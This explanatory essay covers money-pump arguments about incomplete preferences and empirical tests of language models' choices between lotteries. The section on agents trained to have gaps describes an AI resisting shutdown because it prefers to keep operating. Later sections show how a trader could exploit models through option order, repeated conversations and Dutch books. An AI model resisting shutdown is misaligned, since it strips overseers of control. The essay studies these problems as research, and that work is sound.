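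Wentworth had earlier proposed a simpler policy for agents with gaps in their preferences: trade only for something you prefer to what you have. This policy prevents Chang's pump because the agent never gives up the 50% Rome ticket. But it can also make the agent miss an improvement. If the agent starts with the 49% ticket, and the trader offers to swap it for the album ticket and then swap the album ticket for the 50% Rome ticket, the agent refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer the album ticket. It keeps the 49% ticket, although accepting both swaps would have given it the 50% one.

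| Policy | Starts with 50% Rome; offers are the album, then 49% Rome | Starts with 49% Rome; offers are the album, then 50% Rome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose arbitrarily at every gap | 50% Rome, album or 49% Rome | 49% Rome, album or 50% Rome |
| Trade only for something better | 50% Rome | 49% Rome |
| Thornley's policy, with planning | 50% Rome or album | Album or 50% Rome |

In the last column, planning matters as much as memory, because the agent has to treat refusing the first swap as turning down everything the swap would have led to.

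A reader found a flaw in the policy's original wording. If an agent turns down $60 for a 90% chance of $100 and loses, the policy would absurdly forbid it from trading the losing ticket for $50, because $50 is worse than the $60 it turned down. Thornley accepted the point and limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the better option.

Another reader thought it would be safer for an agent to become indifferent between any lotteries it doesn't rank, because this would protect it even if it couldn't foresee the offers. Thornley replied that it wouldn't. An agent with complete preferences can give up a 50% ticket because it expects to be offered a 51% ticket next, and then find only 49% and 48% tickets on offer. It loses a percentage point because its belief was mistaken, even though its preferences have no gaps.

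### The appeal to the Complete Class Theorem

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with what he presented as the missing theorem. He ruled out cyclic preferences because an agent with them would pay a penny for each trade around the cycle. If the agent left two options unranked, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and an agent with no preference either way could hardly object. Having argued for transitivity and completeness, he used the Complete Class Theorem to finish the argument.

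The theorem is about policies, which determine what an agent does given what it observes. Suppose it will either rain or stay dry, and an agent has three policies. The first gives it a utility of 4 in rain and 0 in dry weather, the second gives 0 and 4, and the third gives 1 and 1. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them does, because it gives an expected utility of 2 in either weather. The third policy is also the only one that is not best at any probability of rain, since one of the first two always has an expected utility of at least 2. The theorem generalises this match between being undominated and being best for some set of probabilities.

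Thornley replies that the theorem applies only if each policy is a list of numbers, one for each state of the world. The proof treats these lists as points in space and places a flat surface between the agent's policy and everything that dominates it. The slope of that surface gives the probabilities. An agent with a gap in its preferences between Rome and the album has no single number for either, so the proof can't be applied to it. The swaps Yudkowsky describes don't make the agent's preferences complete, because an agent following Thornley's policy objects to the swap that would complete the loop.

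Yudkowsky objected that a rock has no preferences either, and nobody would cite it as a counterexample. He wanted an example of a powerful agent doing something specific that was neither coherent nor dominated. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor comparison, since it can be described as indifferent between everything, and he restated the structure of the gap. He gave such an example in a later discussion. An agent trades the 50% Rome ticket for the album ticket, trades it back, and then refuses a 51% chance of the album. If its preferences were complete, the first two trades would show indifference, and it would have to accept the improved album ticket. But the agent has lost nothing by refusing, because it doesn't prefer any ticket on offer to the one it still holds.

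Thornley also objected that pumping an agent around a cycle rules out cyclic preferences but doesn't establish transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but leave A and C unranked. A reader proposed a pump for this agent too. The agent chooses between A and C, and if it picks C, it is offered B for a cent and then A for another cent. It ends up with A but is two cents poorer. An agent that foresees these upgrades knows that choosing C leads to A minus two cents, so it takes A at the start. The reader then added a one-cent charge for taking A at the start. The agent still takes A, because losing one cent is better than losing two. It therefore pays a cent to avoid a branch only because that branch contains extra options. Without the upgrades, it would sometimes pick C for free.

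Thornley called this behaviour weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but he pointed out that it isn't dominated, since the agent never settles for something worse than another available result. The reader decided to keep transitivity anyway. Thornley also conceded that he had become less confident that predictions about advanced systems should assume they know the offers in advance. If an agent lacks this knowledge, the reader's first pump works, so there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences. This doesn't give a reason to expect complete preferences, because an agent in Chang's pump that remembers giving up a 50% chance of Rome can refuse the 49% ticket even if it didn't expect the offer.

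### Closing gaps in advance

Even if a trader can't force the agent out of its gaps, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that the agent has a motive to get rid of them itself. In their example, two friends share a pizza and swap toppings only if both agree. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either, the same pattern as with the Rome and album tickets. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they can get from mushroom to pepperoni only through anchovy, they stay stuck with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni.

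They can fix this with a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second. One friend could lose by the deal if one kind of offer comes up more often than the other, so they let chance decide whether each waiver takes effect and set the probabilities so that neither expects to lose.

The same arithmetic works for the tickets. Suppose that in 40 cases out of 120 the agent holds the 49% Rome ticket and can trade it for the album ticket. In the other 80 it holds the album ticket and can trade it for the 50% Rome ticket. An agent that trades only for something better refuses every time. If it instead commits to always trading for the album ticket, and to trading for the 50% Rome ticket with probability one half, the averages change as follows.

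| | 49% Rome | Album | 50% Rome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses every swap | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| After the commitment | 0 | 80 | 40 |

The number of album tickets stays the same, and every 49% ticket becomes a 50% ticket. The agent can see that this change is an improvement without ranking Rome against the album.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any finite set of options in which the agent prefers one to another and does not rank a third against either. If the agent raises the probability of one waiver to 1 and adjusts the other so that the third option comes up exactly as often as before, the only change is that some probability moves from the worse option to the better. They also show that preferences without this pattern fit a utility function. An agent with such gaps therefore has a reason to keep committing itself until it behaves like an expected utility maximiser. Wentworth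 had argued the opposite four years earlier, and credits someone called Nate with changing his mind.

They offer the argument as a sketch and list several weak points. The friends ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign. This is inconsistent, although it could describe a system whose designer or training had set its preferences beforehand. If the friends disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find probabilities that suit them both. A topping may also be valuable only because somebody will later exchange it for a better one, in which case its value changes with time.

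Thornley blames the losses on the way the agent trades. He holds that an agent's preferences concern final outcomes and their probabilities, and that refusing to swap in either direction is a separate habit. This habit is Wentworth's own earlier policy, and it fails whenever the agent can get a better ticket only by first accepting an unranked one. An agent that chooses its whole plan in advance, including any coin tosses, can adopt the plan in the second row of the table without changing its preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* does show that an agent with gaps gains by settling some choices ahead of time. Whether the agent has then "completed its preferences" depends on how it responds to offers its plan didn't cover, which the sketch doesn't address.

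### When the last choice involves chance

A reader who sided with Wentworth and Lorell tried to turn their argument into a pump that works on probabilities. The agent starts with the 49% Rome ticket and can swap it for the album ticket, then swap that for the 50% Rome ticket. Suppose it accepts each swap it is offered half the time. It ends up with 49% Rome in half of all cases, the album in a quarter and 50% Rome in a quarter. Someone then offers, for a small fee, to rewire the agent so that it always accepts the first swap and accepts the second three times in four. It would still end up with the album in a quarter of cases, but it would have 50% Rome in all the rest. The agent should pay, and since it could have behaved this way for free, it has been pumped.

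The arithmetic is right, but the agent in the example doesn't follow Thornley's policy. Thornley's agent plans ahead, so it sees that it can reach the 50% ticket and never settles for 49%. Paying the fee therefore wouldn't improve its chances. The reader reached the same conclusion and withdrew the pump. He now thinks Thornley's policy amounts to picking a plan that no other plan beats, at random if there are several, and carrying it out.

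His other argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose the agent can trade its 49% Rome ticket for a coin toss that delivers the 50% Rome ticket on heads and the album ticket on tails. Heads gives the agent something better than it gave up, and tails gives it something it doesn't rank lower. Accepting never turns out worse, so the reader concluded that refusing is a dominated strategy and that an agent free to refuse is acting against its own interests.

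Thornley replies that the coin toss only "pseudodominates" the 49% ticket, rather than dominating it. One lottery pseudodominates another if it is better in some case and either at least as good or unranked in every other, whereas dominance doesn't allow unranked cases. On tails, the agent has given up a chance of Rome, which it cares about, and the album doesn't make up for that by any of the agent's standards. The two utility functions also leave the lotteries unranked. The 49% ticket scores 0.49 on one and 0.392 on the other, and the coin toss scores 0.45 on both, so neither lottery is better on both.

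He adds that an agent which always followed pseudodominance would have cyclic preferences. Three bets on a wheel with three equal colours are enough to produce a cycle:

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50% Rome | Album | 49% Rome |
| Second | 49% Rome | 50% Rome | Album |
| Third | Album | 49% Rome | 50% Rome |

The first bet is better than the second on red and unranked against it on the other two colours. In the same way, the second is better than the third on blue, and the third is better than the first on green. Yet all three bets are the same lottery, as with Gustafsson's wheel. This is a good reason to reject the principle behind the reader's argument. It also shows that "dominated" has an ambiguity for agents with gaps in their preferences that it doesn't have for other agents. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*,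 discuss the corresponding principle for comparing lotteries by their odds alone.

### Petersen's proof

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) replaces these examples with general results. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no pump can force it into a loss, opportunistic if it avoids losses that its preferences merely permit, and invulnerable if it is both. He doesn't assume transitivity, only that no cycle of preferences and indifferences includes a strict preference.

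His rule has two parts. At each choice, the agent first identifies the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences. It then picks any of these that wasn't beaten by another plan at an earlier point. In Chang's pump, the agent begins with three plans, which lead to 50% Rome, the album and 49% Rome. The first beats the third, so two are left. If the agent then swaps for the album ticket, its preferences alone would again allow the 49% ticket, but the second part of the rule excludes it. The rule never requires the agent to choose something it likes less, because the second part only narrows the set of plans that are already acceptable by its preferences.

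Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule are invulnerable when they know what offers are coming. If chance events intervene, the result still holds for sophisticated choosers, and it holds for naive choosers as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Resolute choosers are safe by construction. He also proves that a sophisticated chooser that applies only the first part of his rule can still miss a sure gain, so an agent with gaps needs to take account of what it has passed up as well as look ahead.

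Premise 1 then fails for completeness, much as it failed for independence when agents were resolute. The drawback is smaller here, because the agent doesn't have to override anything it wants.

### Do the gaps survive?

As an agent turns down more options, there are more options it may no longer accept. One of Thornley's readers suspected that the agent would eventually behave just like one with complete preferences, and that only behavior matters. Thornley partly agreed. After turning down a 50% chance of the album, the agent has to act as if it preferred its Rome ticket to a 49% chance of the album, but it can still lack any preference between the Rome ticket and a 50% or 51% chance. After enough varied decisions, it would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but that could take a very long time or never happen.

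Petersen calls this worry "trammelling" and gives two answers. First, an agent that knows what options it may face picks a complete plan at the outset, and its later choices only carry out that plan. He compares it to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay. Second, an agent may run into options it had never considered. Its gaps close only if such options appear, and even then the number of options it can't rank against each other permanently limits how far they close. He proves this only for cases without chance events.

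A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the first answer avoids the problem, because an agent that settles everything in its initial plan has still been trammelled, just all at once at the start. The objection has some force. An agent that foresaw every choice it would ever make would be as predictable from its first step as an expected utility maximiser. Unlike the maximiser, it could have taken a different first step, but whether that is worth anything depends on what the gap in its preferences is for.

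### Agents trained to have gaps

Thornley wanted agents to have preference gaps so that people could shut them down when necessary. An agent that prefers to go on operating has a reason to resist shutdown, and making it indifferent doesn't reliably remove that reason. If it is indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down later with the same amount of work done, it will prefer shutting down later with slightly more work done, and will give up something to bring that about. An agent with a gap between the two options can refuse to give up anything to shift probability from an early shutdown to a late one, even after the late one is slightly improved. As Thornley points out, no agent with complete preferences can do this.

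The proposal is therefore an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything that happens until shutdown. For example, it prefers the more productive of two ten-step histories, but it doesn't rank any ten-step history against any twenty-step one.

An agent with a gap of this kind may leave the shutdown button alone but doesn't have to, just as refusing the album ticket was permitted but not required. Suppose the agent is equally likely to run for a short time or a long time, and it could spend some of its resources to guarantee the long run. If the run would have been long anyway, spending leaves the agent worse off. If the run would have been short, the agent is comparing histories of different lengths, which it doesn't rank. Not spending pseudodominates spending, but Thornley has rejected pseudodominance as a guide, so something else has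 to stop the agent from spending.

Training might supply it. Thornley and colleagues pursued this idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues with agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. The agents move around gridworlds, small maps made of squares, and can make the game last longer by moving onto squares that contain buttons. The experimenters score each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible game length. Usefulness measures how well the agent performs relative to the length of the game, so a long game doesn't count for more just because it leaves time to achieve more.

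The agents learn from the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, or DReST. As the name suggests, an agent earns less for a history if it has already produced others of that length. A simplified version shows why this leads to random choice. Suppose the agent plays ten games, each either short or long, and each earns 1 point if it plays perfectly. Every earlier game of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9. An agent that always plays long games earns

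1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.51 points.

An agent that alternates between short and long games earns 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 8.19. If the agent can't remember earlier games, it can't alternate, and its best strategy is to choose each length with probability one half, which earns about 8.03 on average. Playing badly lowers the score at either length, so the agent also has a reason to be useful.

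Cullen and colleagues found that agents trained this way scored close to the maximum for both Usefulness and Neutrality, and concluded that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. An agent that is indifferent between lengths could also choose them with equal probability. An agent shows a gap if it keeps randomising when one length offers more than another, and a reward that measures performance relative to length encourages this.

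The experiments show that a learned system can behave as if it had a gap and still be good at its task. But the agent in a gridworld meets no trader and has no offers to remember, so the task doesn't test Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule. Training also produced the gap by rewarding it. One of Thornley's readers suspects that someone who builds the most powerful agent they can, without aiming for gaps, will get something close to an expected utility maximiser, since any agent with gaps has a simpler counterpart without them. Thornley thinks this could well be right, and disputes only that the threat of money pumps would lead a powerful agent that already had gaps to close them.

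## Language models choosing between lotteries

The gridworld agents had gaps in their preferences because their designers rewarded them for having gaps. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are better evidence of what training produces when nobody aims for gaps or for expected utility. They are trained to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers can also ask them directly to choose between two lotteries, price a bet or state a probability.

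The answers can support findings of very different strength:

- A violation: the answers break an axiom or contradict each other.
- A possible pump: someone has worked out trades or bets that would cost the model something if it acted on its answers.
- An actual loss: someone offered the model those trades or bets, and it accepted them and ended up with less.

Tversky looked for inconsistencies in people's preferences, while Sarah Lichtenstein exploited them to take 149 points from a student. A questionnaire can't show that a language model has lost anything, because the model never gives anything up.

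### Reading a preference off a model

The usual method is forced choice, in which the researcher describes two options and tells the model to reply only "A" or "B". A language model gives every possible next word a probability and draws one at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and records how often the model chooses each one. Other researchers remove the randomness by always taking the most likely next word.

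Wording can matter as well as order. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and the option labels, and placed the questions inside long software logs. The rankings they got from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions.

Forcing a model to choose makes its preferences look complete even when they aren't. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead. When the models stated their preferences directly, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral, depending on the model. "Equal preference" suggests indifference, but "depends" could mean either that the model has a preferential gap or only that it needs more details.

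Researchers also use the word "completeness" for several different measurements. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's average confidence in its choices as a proxy for completeness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures the probability that the model picks any option on the menu. Neither measurement involves Thornley's test of improving one option slightly, so neither can distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

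Researchers can elicit a price by asking a model for the lowest price at which it would sell or the highest it would pay. They can also vary the prices of the options and infer a price from the model's choices, as *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) does. Asking for numbers directly can produce inconsistent answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that no single stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the average of such judgments.

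It is also unclear whose preference the answer expresses. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model a single role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because its answers may differ between roles. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose on price alone when the prompt gave it the role of a student on a budget. A model's written reasoning may also contradict its answer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, report a case in which a model had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned at length that it can't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", then chose the $30.

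### How an order effect can look like a cycle

Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. A researcher asks it about 40% tickets for Rome, Lisbon and Oslo:

| Question | Answer | Answer with the order swapped | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rome or Lisbon? | Rome | Lisbon | 50% each |
| Lisbon or Oslo? | Lisbon | Oslo | 50% each |
| Oslo or Rome? | Oslo | Rome | 50% each |

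If a model always chooses the first option, the first set of answers looks like a cycle, in which the model prefers Rome to Lisbon, Lisbon to Oslo and Oslo to Rome. Swapping the options in each question produces the opposite cycle, and averaging the two sets of answers shows no preference. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Llama 3.2 3B always preferred the first option. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias of the same kind, and GPT-4o had little or none.

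Studies treat this behaviour differently. Mazeika and colleagues average a model's choices over the two orders of the options, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. Tak and colleagues count a change of answer as a violation of completeness. The same model could therefore look harmlessly undecided in one study and irrational in the other.

Averaging is a reasonable way to find out what a model prefers, but it hides a weakness that a trader could exploit. A trader writes his own offers, so he controls the order of the words. If he asks this model whether it wants a 39% Rome ticket or would rather keep its 40% one, it gives up a percentage point in a single trade, without needing a cycle of preferences.

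### A questionnaire on the four axioms

In January 2026, Tak and colleagues tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on small open models, including Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), Olmo-3 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1. They always took the model's most likely answer.

| Axiom | Questions | What counts as a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The same pair in both orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow | Different answers, or a refusal to compare |
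| Transitivity | All three pairs from a set of three options | A cycle |
| Continuity | A p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, against a sure $20, with p from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | Switching between lottery and sure thing more than once |
| Independence | Two lotteries, then the same two mixed with a third | A reversed preference |

The score for each axiom is the share of cases without a violation. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored consistently higher than models that answered at once. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar finding from 2024 that models chose almost completely rationally when they reasoned step by step, but were erratic and sometimes ignored the probabilities when they didn't.

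In a separate test, Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble worth up to 15% more or less on average. With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout overtook the sure sum. Models without reasoning often chose the gamble at about the same rate whatever the difference. The prompt did not tell models to maximise money, so the reasoning models did so by default.

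The prompts for continuity and independence did include that instruction, which makes those tests easier. The example for independence offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. A model can pass by comparing $30 with $20. It could get every question of this kind right and still make the Allais choices.

The continuity test also measures something other than continuity. As Andrews points out, continuity conditions rule nothing out when there are only finitely many options. A model that switches more than once has made a more basic mistake, and one that leads straight to a probability pump. Suppose it prefers $20 to the lottery with a 55% chance of $30, but prefers the lottery with a 45% chance to $20. A trader can swap its 55% ticket for $20, and the $20 for a 45% ticket. The model has lost ten percentage points of the chance of the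 same prize and gained nothing. (This is an illustration and not a trade from the study.)

The prices in the same study suggest another possible pump. In every model that Tak and colleagues tested, the average selling price was lower than the average buying price, the reverse of the usual human pattern. As a hypothetical example, if a model would pay $10 for a raffle ticket and sell it for $8, a trader could sell the model the ticket, buy it back and keep $2. The goods in the study included raffle tickets, mugs and notebooks, but the finding is an average over all the goods and doesn't show that the selling price was lower for any particular one.

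Most of the models also strongly preferred an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls to one with an unknown mix. These answers don't establish that the models are averse to ambiguity, which is the preference Elga and Gustafsson's pump exploits. Unlike Ellsberg's, the questions offered bets only on red, so a model might have expected the unknown urn to hold fewer red balls. Tak and colleagues noticed that the version of Olmo-3 without reasoning mostly followed the order of the options, which had made it seem indifferent to ambiguity.

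### Scale and coherence

*Utility Engineering* tested larger models and concluded that language models develop coherent preferences as they grow. Its 23 models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had each model choose between pairs of them. There were too many pairs to ask about them all, so a program picked those likely to be most informative.

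They then fitted a utility function with random noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model should choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives 50% when the averages are equal and approaches 100% as x's average rises further above y's. For example, if x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

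The fit improved with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that Mazeika and colleagues use to measure capability. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, whereas it would be 25% for a model that tossed a coin for each pair.

Their test on lotteries bears most directly on expected utility theory. They estimated a lottery's utility from the model's choices about it, and compared that with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Suppose $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0. A coin toss between them should have a utility of 0.5, so if the model's choices give it 0.6, the error is 0.1. The average error shrank as models became more capable. The same was true when the model had to supply the odds itself, for instance by comparing a Democratic victory in 2028 with victories by particular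 candidates. The correlation between error and exam score in that version was about −0.68.

This is good evidence of a trend, but an average is little help in judging whether a trader could find a pump. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so even a 1% rate would mean more than 200,000 cycles, and a trader needs only one. Random sets of three are also an easy test, because the outcomes often differ so much in value that most models will have no trouble ranking them. The students in Butler and Pogrebna's study also made cyclic choices far more often in one carefully chosen set of gambles than in the others.

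Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a harder test on newer models. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote six variants of each, three with less of what made it attractive and three with more. Each model again had to choose one option from each pair, with the options shown in both orders. It compared all seven versions with each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing A should never fall as A gets better. Each model produced 3,000 series of seven rates, and its score is the share of those series in which the rate never falls.

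| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Model size did not predict coherence. The middle model in the GPT-5.4 family scored higher than the largest one both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model greatly but affected Claude and Nemotron only slightly, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

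When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time on average. Some of the failures are therefore real cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, the improved A to A, and B to the improved A. A trader could use these cycles to build a pump.

But the score doesn't count cycles. A drop from 50% to 48% fails a whole series, as does a drop from 90% to 80%, even though the model still clearly prefers A. A model that rejects all seven versions every time passes. Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote the variants, had the highest score, perhaps partly because its rates hardly changed as the outcomes improved. Reasoning raised the GPT-5.4 models' scores but made the models less likely to show a statistically reliable upward trend, as would be expected if some of the gain came from flatter responses.

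The two studies disagree mostly because they measure coherence differently. Both used forced choices and many of the same statements, but one used random sets of three, which mostly compare very different things, while the other used graded variants, which require a model to track small improvements. The studies also tested different models, but the reversal within the GPT-5.4 family is evidence against a simple rule that coherence grows with size. Ajayi and colleagues did not test lotteries, so the finding that larger models come closer to expected utility over lotteries still stands for the models of 2024.

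*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the assumption that cycles are just noise around one ranking. It tested gpt-oss-20b, among others, on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. One of its measures is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a model picks x over y and y over z at least half the time each, it picks x over z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. A model that picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% and x over z only 60% fails this test, although its preferences contain no cycle.

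Mazeika and colleagues' formula can also produce such failures, because it allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. The paper's other checks therefore matter more. They compare the choices with a generic model of noisy utility and hold the prompt and the order of the options fixed. The inconsistencies remained under these checks, and the paper argues that several rankings predict the choices better than a single ranking does.

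Like Regenwetter and colleagues' academic, a model that shifts between rankings need not have a cycle in its preferences at any given moment. It may still be easy to exploit, because it usually starts each conversation with no memory of the last. If the model turns down an offer, a trader can repeat it in new conversations until the model's ranking leads it to accept.

### Dutch books against stated probabilities

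In theory, inconsistent probabilities are easier to turn into losses than inconsistent preferences, because a computer can search for the best set of bets. Andrews reports that in 2025 Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper showed how to construct Dutch books from language models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences, and proposed correcting the answers afterwards. Andrews doesn't say which models they used or how much a trader could have made, so his account supports only the claim that such pumps are possible.

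Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test current models in much more detail. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for probabilities about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about every combination of ranges except the impossible and the certain one, which makes 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. The study covers 100 stock-date pairs and 365,100 answers.

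In one case, a model gave a probability of 40.00% to a stock's return falling in one range, 38.33% to it falling in the next, and 81.67% to it falling in either. The last number should be the sum of the other two, which is 78.33%. A trader could buy a $1 ticket on each separate range from the model for 78.33 cents in total, and sell it a $1 ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents. Whatever the return, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 3.34 cents. Counting the three $1 tickets as $3 staked, the profit is about 1.1 cents per dollar.

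Andrews and Sarkar used linear programming to find the most profitable set of bets. If pᵢ is the probability the model states for event i, bᵢ is the trader's stake on it (negative if he bets against it), and 1ᵢ is 1 if it happens and 0 if not, the guaranteed profit is

max over b of the min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Without the limit on total stakes, a trader could make any Dutch book as profitable as he liked by betting more. If the trader can make 1.1 cents per dollar, the model could become coherent by changing each stated probability by at most 1.1 percentage points, and no smaller maximum would be enough.

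The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was more coherent than all the newer models in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for their more detailed experiments because it looked unusually coherent in early trials on other data. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less across models than coherence did.

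Randomness explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, since 95% of its answers were identical across five attempts. The prompt had a much larger effect:

- Adding up how often past returns had fallen in each range, and including the totals, made the answers more coherent. Telling the model to do the counting itself made them much less so.
- Naming the company made them slightly less coherent, and a news headline had a larger effect in the same direction.
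- Irrelevant remarks made them less coherent too, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". The worst remarks increased the profit about tenfold.
- Asking about an event and its opposite together reduced the profit, and asking about all 14 events together almost eliminated it.

Questions that linked two stocks or several days produced more incoherence, even when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events the same. They tested these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B, so other models may respond differently.

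Rewording a question can be enough to make a model's answers exploitable. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found their probabilities nearly coherent as long as the question format stayed the same. Combining answers to different formats, or to a claim and its negation, allowed guaranteed profits of up to 15 cents per dollar. The largest came from the 7-billion-parameter model, on facts it was unsure about. This is a single-author preprint on small models, but it agrees with Andrews and Sarkar that the prompt matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes the possible faults more finely, testing for Dutch books when an event is renamed, when one event includes another, and when probabilities should add up to a fixed total.

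### Whether models act on the odds they state

A Dutch book assumes that the model would bet at the probabilities it states. Loomes and Pogrebna found that the prices people stated were a poor guide to what they would choose, and the same could be true of models. Andrews describes a February 2026 study in which Yamin and colleagues asked models for both probabilities and decisions, to see whether the two were consistent.

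One condition is that the stated belief should fully explain the decision. Suppose a model estimates that two patients each have a 30% chance of having a disease, but reliably recommends treatment for only one of them, although treatment would help or harm them equally. Something about the patients has affected the decision without affecting the stated probability. A researcher can detect this without knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against an unnecessary treatment.

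In simplified diagnosis tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities left out some of the information that their decisions revealed. The difference was small for the strongest models. For those models, a Dutch book based on stated probabilities may be a fair guide to the bets they would take, at least in tasks of this kind. A weaker model might refuse the bets that a trader based on its stated probabilities, and it might also accept others that those probabilities would rule out.

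### Andrews's proposal

Most of these studies check a few consequences of an axiom. In *Revealed Rationality*, from August 2026, Andrews proposes tests that detect any inconsistency in a set of answers. The tests use theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but for a finite number of choices. If the answers pass, some set of probabilities or some utility function fits all of them. Each test gives a number that is zero when the answers are consistent and could be used as a score or as a penalty during training.

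The test for probabilities is the Dutch book calculation that Andrews and Sarkar later used. In the test for preferences, the model is given a budget and a list of prices and is asked what it would buy. Suppose one kind of ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $1 if it lands tails. In one market, heads tickets cost 30 cents and tails tickets cost 60 cents. In a second market, the prices are reversed. The model has $3 to spend in each.

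| Market | The model buys | Cost | Cost of its other purchase there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads 30¢, tails 60¢ | 2 heads, 4 tails | $3.00 | $2.40 |
| Heads 60¢, tails 30¢ | 4 heads, 2 tails | $3.00 | $2.40 |

In each market, the model could have bought the bundle it chose in the other market and had 60 cents left over. No utility function that values more tickets over fewer is consistent with both purchases. The two bundles are the same lottery, a 50% chance of $2 and a 50% chance of $4. A trader who bought each bundle where it cost $2.40 and sold it to the model for $3.00 in the other market would make $1.20 in total. Andrews's penalty here would be 0.2, because the contradiction disappears only if we ignore comparisons with anything that costs 80% of the budget or more.

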